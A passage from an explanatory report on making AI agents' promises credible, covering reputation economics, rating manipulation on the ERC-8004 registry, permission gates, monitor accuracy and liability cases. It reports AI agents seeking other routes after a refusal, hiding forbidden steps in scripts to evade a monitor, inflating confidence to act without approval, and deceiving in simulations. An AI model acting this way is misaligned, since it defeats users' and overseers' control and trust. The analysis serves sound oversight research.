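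If players can change their names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with him again, so the rule fails. The players could agree that everyone will stop cooperating after any defection. That would deter cheats, but a single malicious or accidental defection would end all cooperation, and in a large population someone defects by accident almost every round.

In a more robust arrangement, newcomers have to cooperate with established players even though established players sometimes defect against them. If 10% of players leave each round and mistakes are rare, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A player who cheats and then changes his name faces these defections again, and he can't defect against newcomers himself until he is re-established. This loss is just enough to cancel the 1 point he gained by cheating.

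The newcomers have done nothing wrong, but nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. An old name has to be worth enough more than a new one to keep people from switching. Taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference, because established players receive part of what the newcomers lose. In this example, the arrangement yields about 5% less than full cooperation would.

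As examples of dues, Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who expected anyone without a record to send their card first. A new AI agent might have to work cheaply or accept payment only after the job. The arrangement also requires others to respond sensibly to a record, which the models in *CoopEval* did badly.

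### When a good name is worth abandoning

Suppose the traveller's assistant hires another agent to book her hotel, and nobody knows who runs that agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice facing such an agent, or whoever controls it. The agent can keep earning fees, or it can take the money it currently holds for customers and start again under a new name.

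In the model, reputation has two parts. The level is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports that rating. Both run from 0 to 1. In the baseline version, the agent's business is proportional to the square root of their product, so a perfect rating with a maturity of 0.04 attracts only a fifth of the maximum business.

Let B be the business that the agent handles each month, f the share it earns in fees and θ the share it could steal. Returning under a new name costs k, and a new name attracts business of B₀. If reputations change very slowly and a new name attracts too little money to be worth stealing, the agent stays honest when

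fB / (1 − δ) ≥ θB − k + δfB₀ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning fees indefinitely, and the right side is the stolen money, minus the cost of returning under a new name, plus the fees earned under that name.

In the baseline, f is 6% and θ is 70%. If the most successful agent handles €1,000 a month, the other baseline values are equivalent to k = €50 and B₀ = €10. With δ at 0.9, the condition gives the results below. The last two columns add a stake, a deposit worth 10% of monthly business that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up this money costs the agent 3% of the stake each month.

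| Monthly business | Honest, no stake | Cheating, no stake | Honest, 10% stake | Cheating, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | €180 | €165 | €171 | €135 |
| €600 | €360 | €375 | €342 | €315 |
| €1,000 | €600 | €655 | €570 | €555 |

Without a stake, the agent is honest until it handles about €446 a month and cheats above that. A better reputation makes it less trustworthy here, because each extra euro of monthly business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the proceeds of theft. The effect reverses for a more patient agent with a δ of 0.95, because each extra euro then adds €1.20 to the value of honesty, and cheating doesn't pay at any volume of business. Higher fees also raise the value of honesty, much like Klein and Leffler's price premium, so competition that lowers fees can make the best-rated agents the riskiest to hire.

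The stake removes the temptation to cheat at every size in the table. Cheating still earns the agent 60 cents from each extra euro, compared with 57 for honesty, but at these sizes the difference is too small to cover the €50 cost of returning.

This result assumes that an agent that cheats always forfeits the stake. If that happened only half the time, an agent handling €600 a month would expect about €345 from cheating and €342 from honesty, so cheating would again be more profitable. The formula also assumes that the cheating agent never gets more than €10 of business a month under its new name. If it could quickly build a good reputation under that name, the stake would have to be larger.

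Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent puts less effort into quality as the required stake rises, because extra business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. They also find that losing a name generally deters better than a bad rating under the same name, since an agent that keeps its name also keeps much of its track record. A market therefore loses most of its deterrent if it treats theft as one bad review among hundreds.

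The ability to change names matters much more for an agent that holds money than for one that checks fares. A fare-checking agent that skips a Friday search gains a few cents, which is rarely enough to justify abandoning its name.

### What is the score about?

A score helps the traveller only if the system that earned it is the one that will do her job. An operator can change an agent's model, instructions or tools without changing its name, so a score attached only to the name may have been earned by a different system.

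| Score attached to | What it tells a user | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A name | How the agents behind that name have behaved | The owner sells the name or changes the agent |
| A model version | How the model behaves across many products | This operator's instructions or tools are unusual |
| A configuration | How this exact combination of model, instructions and tools behaves | The record is short, because every update starts a new one |
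| A provider or operator | How well the company runs its agents | The company runs good and bad agents |

A score for the model version could draw on the experience of many users, but it would average over their different prompts. In the supply-contract game, changing the prompt was enough to cut breaches sharply, so the traveller could learn little about her own assistant from such a score.

Scores attached to names are the most common and the easiest to inherit. Suppose an agent has 900 ratings averaging 4.8 out of 5, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model whose ratings average 3.0. After another 100 ratings, the overall average is still 4.62, so those 100 customers relied on a score that came mostly from the old model.

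The market could give recent ratings more weight so that the score adapts quickly to a new model. If each new rating counts for 10% of the score, the score falls to about 3.6 after ten bad experiences. But the same rule also lets an old model recover quickly after breaking its promises. A single rating of 1 would lower a score of 4.8 to about 4.4, and ten good ratings would bring it back to almost 4.7.

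### A public registry and its ratings

The largest experiment with open reputations for AI agents is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It proposes three public registries: one gives each agent an identity, one collects ratings, and one records independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent without permission from a central operator. The registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later.

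Under the *ERC-8004* standard, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the file describing the agent can be edited, but the ratings stay attached to the token's number. In the standard's discussion thread, one developer objected that a rated agent might not perform the same way after a sale.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected everything recorded in the identity and rating registries up to 13 May 2026. They found no live deployment of the registry for independent checks.

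| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of ratings citing no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
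| Median cost of lifting a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and just 76 reviewers had written all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. That alone doesn't prove collusion, since unrelated customers of one exchange could share a source. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels.

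Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged ratings may be automated filler rather than promotion.

Manipulation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the contract sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker needs one rating of

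(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one perfect rating would raise the median agent above 90. The only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, and the owner can get around this by opening another account.

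The standard's developers never intended the raw average as a measure of trust. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that fake identities can still inflate scores, and relies on other services to decide which reviewers to believe. That division of labour is reasonable, but Xiong and colleagues found that services to score reviewers didn't yet exist.

Their recommended fixes include using the median rating, requiring proof of payment, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. The first two are weak by themselves. If an agent has seven honest ratings, an attacker can control its median by adding eight fake ones, which would cost about 3 cents on BNB Smart Chain. An owner who pays his own agent gets the money back, so proof of payment adds little more than the transaction fee to the cost of a fake rating.

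The standard requires no stake. In the same discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a contributor argued that a built-in bond would suit too few of the tasks agents do, and that users should choose their own safeguards. But the traveller's assistant would then have to find out which safeguards an agent has before hiring it.

### Limiting what a false reputation can buy

More than 550,000 agent identities had been registered on blockchains by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Their system allows fake names to exist but limits how much money they can attract. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to agents it has dealt with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can cover it.

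Suppose honest agents have extended two trust links of €10 each to a fraudster's agents. The fraudster can create thousands more names and have them vouch for one another for any amount, but every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of those two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most €20 at risk at any time. A payment ties up trust along its route until the buyer reports the result. A good report frees that trust for reuse, and a bad one removes it permanently.

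The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a hotel booking but not for very small jobs. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in total, as far as Xiong and colleagues could trace. A new seller also has to buy its first link from one of a set of trusted agents, so honest newcomers have to pay to enter this system too.

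An agent can also build a misleading reputation without fake reviews. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it can accept only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent completes 99 jobs worth €5 each, then takes €2,000 for the hundredth and disappears without doing it. It kept 99% of its promises, but its customers lost 80% of the money they entrusted to it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular kinds of work, each signed by someone who can vouch for it. They would also limit the value of the transactions a little-known agent may handle. The traveller can likewise judge her own assistant separately for each kind of work. Fifty punctual fare checks are good evidence that the next one will be punctual, but almost no evidence of what the assistant will do when it finds a cheap fare at 3 am.

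### One identity that lasts

Several recent proposals would give agents a more durable identity. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model, harness and server as replaceable. It sets rules for who may authorise a successor and for preventing two servers from both acting as the agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) uses the same division to test whether different models stay faithful to one declared identity, but it doesn't try to establish that two runs belong to the same accountable party.

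These proposals would help a user who wants to keep her assistant when she changes provider, but they can make reputation less reliable. If the agent officially remains the same when its model is replaced, the new model inherits the old one's score. Agents that learn from experience can also change without anyone replacing anything. *Governable Individuals* (2026) argues that a registered name then outlasts whatever it originally named, and that no existing scheme defines an identity that survives continual learning.

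A lasting identity for one agent doesn't prevent its owner from creating another. Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier to solve this problem. An intermediary verifies who someone is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in a given market. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it can't connect the pseudonym to the person. Anyone may still trade under an uncertified name, but others will distrust that name. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept being distrusted until they build a reputation.

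They also considered charging for each new name, but preferred the identifier because a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats would exclude poorer honest users.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to a person or company, because software can be copied without limit. It would be weaker if companies were cheap to set up. But it would let a market treat good and bad records differently. A breach could count against every agent the owner runs, while praise would count only for the configuration that earned it. An owner would then gain nothing by renaming an agent, and a new model would have to earn its own score.

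### A name too expensive to abandon

The traveller's position is different if her assistant comes from a large provider. The company has a brand, contracts and a legal address, so its k in the hotel agent's formula is very large. It can't take its customers' money and reappear next month under a new name.

The large provider's users lack the public history that Friedman and Resnick assume, in which every player can see everything every name has done. The traveller's conversations with her assistant are private, and so are everyone else's. If she notices a missed Friday check, she probably won't write about it, and if she does, her readers can't tell whether it happens to one user in ten or one in a million. n is therefore close to zero for ordinary broken promises.

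Dramatic failures attract more publicity than small, frequent ones, so companies have a stronger reason to prevent them. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails made the news, although the story would probably have spread less widely if she did not direct alignment work at Meta.

Providers have the missing history of their agents' behaviour in their logs. When OpenAI publishes how often its models falsely claim to be working in the background, users can respond to failures they never experienced themselves. However, the company chooses what to count and when to publish. Outside tests such as Andon Labs' vending simulations are more independent, but they measure behaviour in invented situations.

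Even a large provider that can't easily abandon its own name can replace the names of its models. It releases new models every few months, and bad publicity about one version tends to stay with that version. Sometimes this is fair, but Claude Opus 4.8's cleaner record in the vending simulation was poor evidence about the later model that went back to deception. If the traveller wants a record that the company can't easily leave behind, she should keep it under the provider's name rather than the model's.

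Operators can change names even more easily. A travel company whose assistant has annoyed customers can relaunch it overnight with a new name and a friendlier voice, but the same model and instructions. Travellers should therefore look up complaints under the name of the company that takes their payment, because that name is much harder to change than the assistant's.

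## Which promises can software enforce?

A company that can't escape a bad reputation by changing its name has a reason to keep its promises, but software can sometimes make breaking a promise impossible. An agent told "never rebook without asking" may lose that instruction when its context is compacted, or may fail to follow it. But if the booking system rejects every change the traveller hasn't confirmed, the agent can't change her flight on its own.

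### A rebooking request at 3 am

This check has to sit outside the model. The harness that calls its tools is a natural place for approval checkpoints, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for the checks, which would handle a cheap fare roughly as follows:

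1. The model writes a request to move the traveller to Thursday's flight, which costs €40 less. So far this is only text.
2. The harness compares the request with its deny rules, which block some actions unconditionally, such as cancelling the whole trip.
3. It then tries the allow rules, which let low-risk actions through. A fare search would pass here, but a rebooking doesn't.
4. Anything left over goes to the traveller. Her phone shows the new flight, the price and whether she could undo the change.
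5. If she is asleep, the agent waits. The fare may expire, but her booking stays as it was.
6. If she approves, the software issues a single-use permit for that flight at that price, and the booking system accepts no change without one.

In step 5, the agent has to wait by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling users clearly that the agent pauses if they don't respond. Step 6 is there because the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent executes, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls approval laundering. If the traveller approved only "a cheaper flight to Lisbon", the agent could book one with a nine-hour stop.

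The gate also has to cover every way the assistant can make a booking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. If the assistant also has a web browser and the traveller's airline password, it may rebook on the airline's website.

### Five kinds of promise

Computer scientists divide requirements on a program into two classes, which *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines informally. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", and a liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen. Fred Schneider's early monitors could only halt a program, so they could enforce only safety properties. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), Ligatti and colleagues later described monitors that can also replace, suppress and insert actions,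 which lets them enforce some liveness properties.

The rebooking promise is a safety property, so halting the agent is enough. The Friday check needs software that can insert an action. (Strictly, the midnight deadline makes this a safety property too, since a missed Friday can't be undone. But a monitor that can only halt things has nothing to halt.)

A promise with no deadline is even harder to enforce. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) note in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that a promise to respond eventually can't be shown to be broken while the record is unfinished, because the response might still come. If the assistant promises to follow up on a refund but gives no date, software can't identify a breach until someone declares the job over.

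| Kind of promise | Example | What software can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from a listed action | "I will never rebook without asking you" | No change goes through a gated route without her approval |
| Act at a set time | "I will check the fare every Friday" | The job starts if the service is up, and she gets an alert if no result arrives |
| Follow a procedure | "I will read the cancellation terms before I suggest a flight" | The suggestion stays blocked until the agent has opened the terms |
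| Reach a result | "I will get you to Lisbon for under €150" | The agent can't pay more than €150, but it may not find a seat |
| Use good judgment | "I will only suggest changes worth your while" | Suggestions meet a stand-in rule, such as a minimum saving of €50 |

The guarantees get weaker further down the table because less of each promise is visible in the agent's tool calls. Software can detect that the agent opened the cancellation terms, but not whether it took account of the clause about hand luggage. Whether the agent achieves a promised result also depends on the airline. And an agent can satisfy a stand-in rule without serving its purpose, for example by suggesting a flight that saves €60 but leaves at 5 am. *Let the Agent Do It?* finds that agents can also respect every permission and still exceed the scope of the task. Software can't prevent breaches of promises like these,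 so penalties afterwards may be necessary.

### How well do rules for agents work?

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks what the agent has done. One example requires approval before a refund and caps refunds at $42. The machine starts in a state that bars refunds. Approval moves it out of that state, but it still rejects a refund of $50. The model receives a short explanation of each rejection and can try again.

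ContrAgent was tested on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and hotels. Company policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

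Putting the rules in the prompt prevented most breaches, but it also left more than a quarter of the useful work undone. This loss grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what the policy permitted, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. Prompting was also less reliable with a weaker model, blocking only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

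The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is old, and newer models probably refuse fewer permitted tasks. The benchmark also supplies its policies in a precise, structured form, which real companies seldom do. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

In *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates rules written in ordinary language into a form that software can check. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. Two earlier systems, which judge each action as it comes up, caught 34 and 40. Each check took 0.27 seconds, or 4.38 seconds with the translation, though an operator could translate the rules once and store the result.

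VIGIL's errors show where such systems are weak. In one run, it missed a violation because the agent carried out the forbidden steps inside a script, where the monitor couldn't detect them. In another, the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single event.

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. Nearly half of the test runs contained a violation, which would be far too many in real use. If only one run in a hundred did, 1,000 runs would produce about 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Generic rules can have an even higher false-alarm rate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on an agent, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

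Rules written for one task do better. *TraceGrant* (2026) used software to generate 97 such rules and found that five were too strict and none were too permissive. With a sample of 97, the true rate of overly permissive rules could still be about 3%. Speed is rarely an obstacle, since the deterministic checks in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) took less than a millisecond.

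Some researchers accept weaker guarantees to cover more behaviour. The contracts in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) include preconditions, hard and soft limits and recovery steps, and an agent satisfies them with a stated probability rather than always. That might be enough for a promise to keep messages brief, but the traveller should want a guarantee that always holds when the promise is about spending her money.

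### When approval becomes a habit

Software that perfectly enforces an agent's promise to ask before acting guarantees only that the user pressed "approve", and users press it readily. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic also ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, inserting a dangerous command into a coding session as if it were a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. A model that reviewed the same requests caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

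Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 148 unwanted actions went ahead under rules that participants had written. Participants had approved 133 of them, mostly because their rules required the agent to ask and they then said yes. The prompts are often poor, too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of file damage partly to user review, and notes that prompts show commands rather than their effects.

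Most of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent may ask permission hundreds of times in a session. A travel assistant that asks twice a month, and shows a flight and a price, should get more careful answers. It would lose this advantage if it also asked permission for every fare search.

An agent can ask for approval less often if it works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm and its actions are approved automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing doesn't work for a rebooking, which has to take effect outside the sandbox.

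Another way is to have a second model decide whether to allow an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that this is often the only alternative to asking the user that commercial agents offer. Anthropic's version wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and missed 17% of those that overstepped, according to company figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. That is better than a tired human would do, but with that miss rate, the check can't support a promise that an agent will never overstep.

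### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

An assistant could also ask only when it is unsure. It would state its confidence before each action, and the software would let it proceed alone above some threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent can't fully achieve three things at once:

- Helpfulness, which means choosing the actions with the highest reward.
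- Calibration, which means reporting a confidence equal to its true chance of success.
- Autonomy, which means acting without requesting human approval.

Suppose a software check lets an assistant rebook a trip without asking only if it reports being at least 90% sure that the traveller will be pleased. The best available change is one it is 70% sure about. If it chooses that change and reports 70%, the check stops it from acting alone, so it can't be helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. It can give up autonomy by reporting 70% and asking the traveller, or give up calibration by reporting 90% and acting alone. It can also give up some helpfulness by picking a safer, less useful change that it really is 90% sure about.

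Training can push a model towards the second option. Let p be its true chance of success, r_min the threshold and R the reward for the action. Suppose training penalises miscalibration by the squared error, with weight w_C, and rewards acting alone with weight w_A. Exaggerating just enough to pass the threshold then pays when

w_A R > w_C (r_min − p)²

If w_C is 1 and acting alone is worth 0.1, an assistant that is 70% sure gains 0.1 by reporting 90% and loses 0.2² = 0.04. If it is 50% sure, reporting 90% would lose it 0.4² = 0.16, more than the 0.1 it would gain, so it reports truthfully. The assistant therefore exaggerates in the moderately doubtful cases, which the threshold was meant to catch.

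The company can sometimes allow for exaggeration by raising the threshold. To let through everything above 60% in this example, it could demand about 92%, because exaggerating that far would be worthwhile only when the true figure was above 60%. But to let through only cases above 90%, it would have to demand 122%, which is impossible.

Lovén and colleagues resolve the conflict by fixing a rule in advance and enforcing it from outside the agent. Before any fare appears, somebody lists the situations in which the agent may act alone. The agent hands over everything else, including listed cases where its confidence is too low, and software blocks any departure from this plan. The agent then gains nothing by exaggerating. The rule gives up some autonomy to keep helpfulness and calibration at their maximum. Autonomy falls by the share of tasks handed over, so an agent that hands over 20% of its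 tasks has an autonomy of 80%.

This depends on two strong assumptions. One is that whoever receives the hard cases will handle them as well as possible. The traveller can't do that at 3 am when the fare expires in twenty minutes, and someone who approves 97% of requests isn't doing it either.

The enforcement also has to work, including on the agent's reports of its own confidence. Software can check whether an action is on the list, but not how confident the agent should have been. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 150 outcomes would be enough to tell whether an agent that reports 90% confidence is right only 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way, but few travellers rebook that many flights.

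The traveller's own rule avoids the second problem. If every rebooking needs her approval, the assistant can't bypass her by reporting high confidence. It might still exaggerate its confidence to persuade her, so the approval screen should show her the flight and price instead of the assistant's confidence.

The definition of calibration also matters. Companies often use a weaker test, which an agent passes if 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out well. If 80% of everything it assesses turns out well, an agent could pass by reporting 80% every time, and with a threshold of 75% it would have all three properties. Lovén and colleagues reasonably reply that such a report gives no information about the decision at hand.

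Their experiment is less persuasive than the proof. They drew 32 answers to each question from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and used a formula to select one. Calibration error was 41% higher when the formula heavily rewarded clearing the threshold than when it rewarded calibration alone. But the researchers wrote the formula, so this result mostly confirms the arithmetic. The experiment didn't measure how much today's trained assistants exaggerate.

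### Why publishing the model isn't enough

If the worry is what the agent will do, its provider could let everyone inspect it. Game theorists have studied this idea since Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player in a game submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

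With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get 2 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate in a single round without relying on reputation or a court.

This works because each side can tell from the code what the program will do, and because the published program is the one that runs. A published neural network doesn't meet the first condition, because its weights are billions of numbers and none of them corresponds to "ask before rebooking". *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that researchers have the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons and still mostly can't explain its behaviour. Outsiders can test the published model, but the results cover only the situations they try.

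Comparing weight files doesn't help much either. Two agents with identical weights will tend to respond alike to the same input, but that response may still be a bad one. The weights also don't include the operator's instructions, the tools or the stored memory, any of which can determine whether the traveller's promise is kept.

The code of a permission gate is much easier to inspect than the agent's reasoning. It may be a page long, and a programmer can read it and see that no booking goes through without a permit. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues more generally that a commitment is easier to trust when a simple automatic mechanism, separate from the agent's reasoning, carries it out.

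### What secure hardware can certify

The traveller still needs to know that the gate now running is the one somebody inspected. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that can help, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner (confidentiality), prevents tampering with the code as it runs (integrity), and lets outsiders verify which code is running (remote attestation).

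In attestation, the hardware signs a statement that includes a hash of the loaded code. The traveller's phone could compare this hash with the hash of the version an auditor approved. The travel company could attest to its model in the same way, which would show her which model she was using but not how it would behave.

Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets despite this protection by observing a processor's timing, memory access patterns or speculative execution. But the protection is practical, since it slows a language model on recent Nvidia chips by less than 7%.

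Their paper is about promises to forget. A program in protected hardware can verifiably delete what it learned, whereas a person can't prove that she has forgotten something. In one of their examples, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days, knowing only that the most he will pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will double the price if the customer buys, so the customer hides his interest by refusing prices he would otherwise accept. The shopkeeper then does best to start at 0.3, and earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shopkeeper who provably forgets can charge 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

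The traveller could benefit from a similar arrangement. Her assistant might tell a hotel's agent the most she would pay, so the two could quickly find out whether a deal was possible. If it wasn't, the hotel's agent would delete the figure. Without that guarantee, a hotel that learned she would pay €200 could quote her €200 next time.

The certificate covers only what happens inside the protected hardware, so the code must also stop the hotel's agent from sending the figure out before deleting it. Even then, the hotel can infer from the answer "no deal" that her limit is below its lowest price.

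### Who writes, runs and changes the rules

Attestation shows that a gate is running, but someone still chose the rule it applies. The travel company could define "approval" to include a box the traveller ticked when she signed up. It could give the assistant a second route to the booking system that bypasses the gate. Or it could later load a new version of the rule, and she would see that the hash had changed only if her phone was still checking it.

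*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's owner define and sign its rules, that each version remain on record, and that the software issue a signed receipt for each decision. The traveller could then prove which rule applied on the night of a disputed booking if she received the receipts, but she would also need to understand the rule. Xiao and colleagues translate their formal rules back into ordinary language so that a person can review them. Such a review might have caught VIGIL's missing "bulk".

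A company also cannot enforce its rules outside its own systems. Reid and colleagues emphasise that the available controls, and who can use them, change when agents deal with other organisations. The travel company can put a gate on its own assistant but not on the hotel agent that the assistant hires. It can only limit the money and information it gives that agent.

The traveller is safer if someone other than the travel company controls at least one check. Her bank may be able to require her confirmation for each card payment, and the travel company can't switch that off. The bank's check wouldn't stop the assistant from moving her to a worse flight at no charge, so she would still want the company's own check.

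### What strict limits cost

A strict rule makes the traveller miss overnight fares, but she can still get some of them by approving narrow cases in advance, such as a same-day flight that leaves after 8 am, has no stops and saves at least €50. Software can check all four conditions without relying on the assistant's judgment.

She has to write the rule in March without knowing what will come up in May. The qualifying flight might land at an airport two hours from her hotel, because she never thought to mention airports. If such a rule saved her €60 on each of nine trips and cost her €400 on the tenth, she would be €140 ahead, but she might reasonably prefer to give up that gain to avoid the €400 loss.

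If the airline offers free cancellation, a better arrangement is possible. The software could let the assistant book the cheaper seat at 3 am but forbid it to give up the original. She would then choose between the two at breakfast, and the worst likely outcome is a temporary charge on her card.

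## Who answers for a broken promise?

Suppose the traveller's assistant finds a way around the booking system's checks and moves her to a flight she didn't want, and she spends €400 undoing the change. She can't get the money from the assistant, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by a senior judge, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement starts from the position that an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't be liable.

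Some agents control money and can forfeit a stake without a court's involvement. But unless the agent minds losing it, the loss hurts only the person who put up the money. Shutting the agent down is no better, because its owner can start another copy. A penalty therefore has to fall on a person or company that minds paying and can change how the agent works.

### How a penalty reaches the agent

In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German company offering cosmetic treatments, told a website visitor that its managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery, and offered an appointment. The two men are doctors but have no such qualification. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent a formal warning to the company, which would bear any consequences of the chatbot's false claim. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then added an instruction to answer questions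 about specialist titles neutrally, and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor.

Liability adds a term to the basic condition for keeping a promise. Let L be what a breach costs the company in compensation or fines, and r the chance that it has to pay. Breaking the promise is then unprofitable if

g ≤ pδv / (1 − δ) + rL

Suppose again that the traveller notices one breach in ten, and that half of the breaches she notices now end with the company paying her €400. Then r is 0.05, and the limit rises from €1.80 to €21.80, which is enough to deter an unapproved rebooking for a €10 commission.

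Agents also break promises when nobody gains from it, and in those cases liability matters because it affects how much the company spends on prevention. Suppose a confirmation gate costs €20,000 a year and would prevent 200 unapproved rebookings a year, each costing a customer €400. The gate would prevent €80,000 in customer losses, but it would save the company money only if the company had to cover more than a quarter of those losses.

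The operator will usually be the easier company to pursue. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. An operator that has to pay can try to recover the money from its supplier, if their contract allows it, or switch to a more reliable model.

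### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite, that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the lower fare. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

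Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

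He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20, since the fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88.)

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so an airline that produced its terms might have had a better result.

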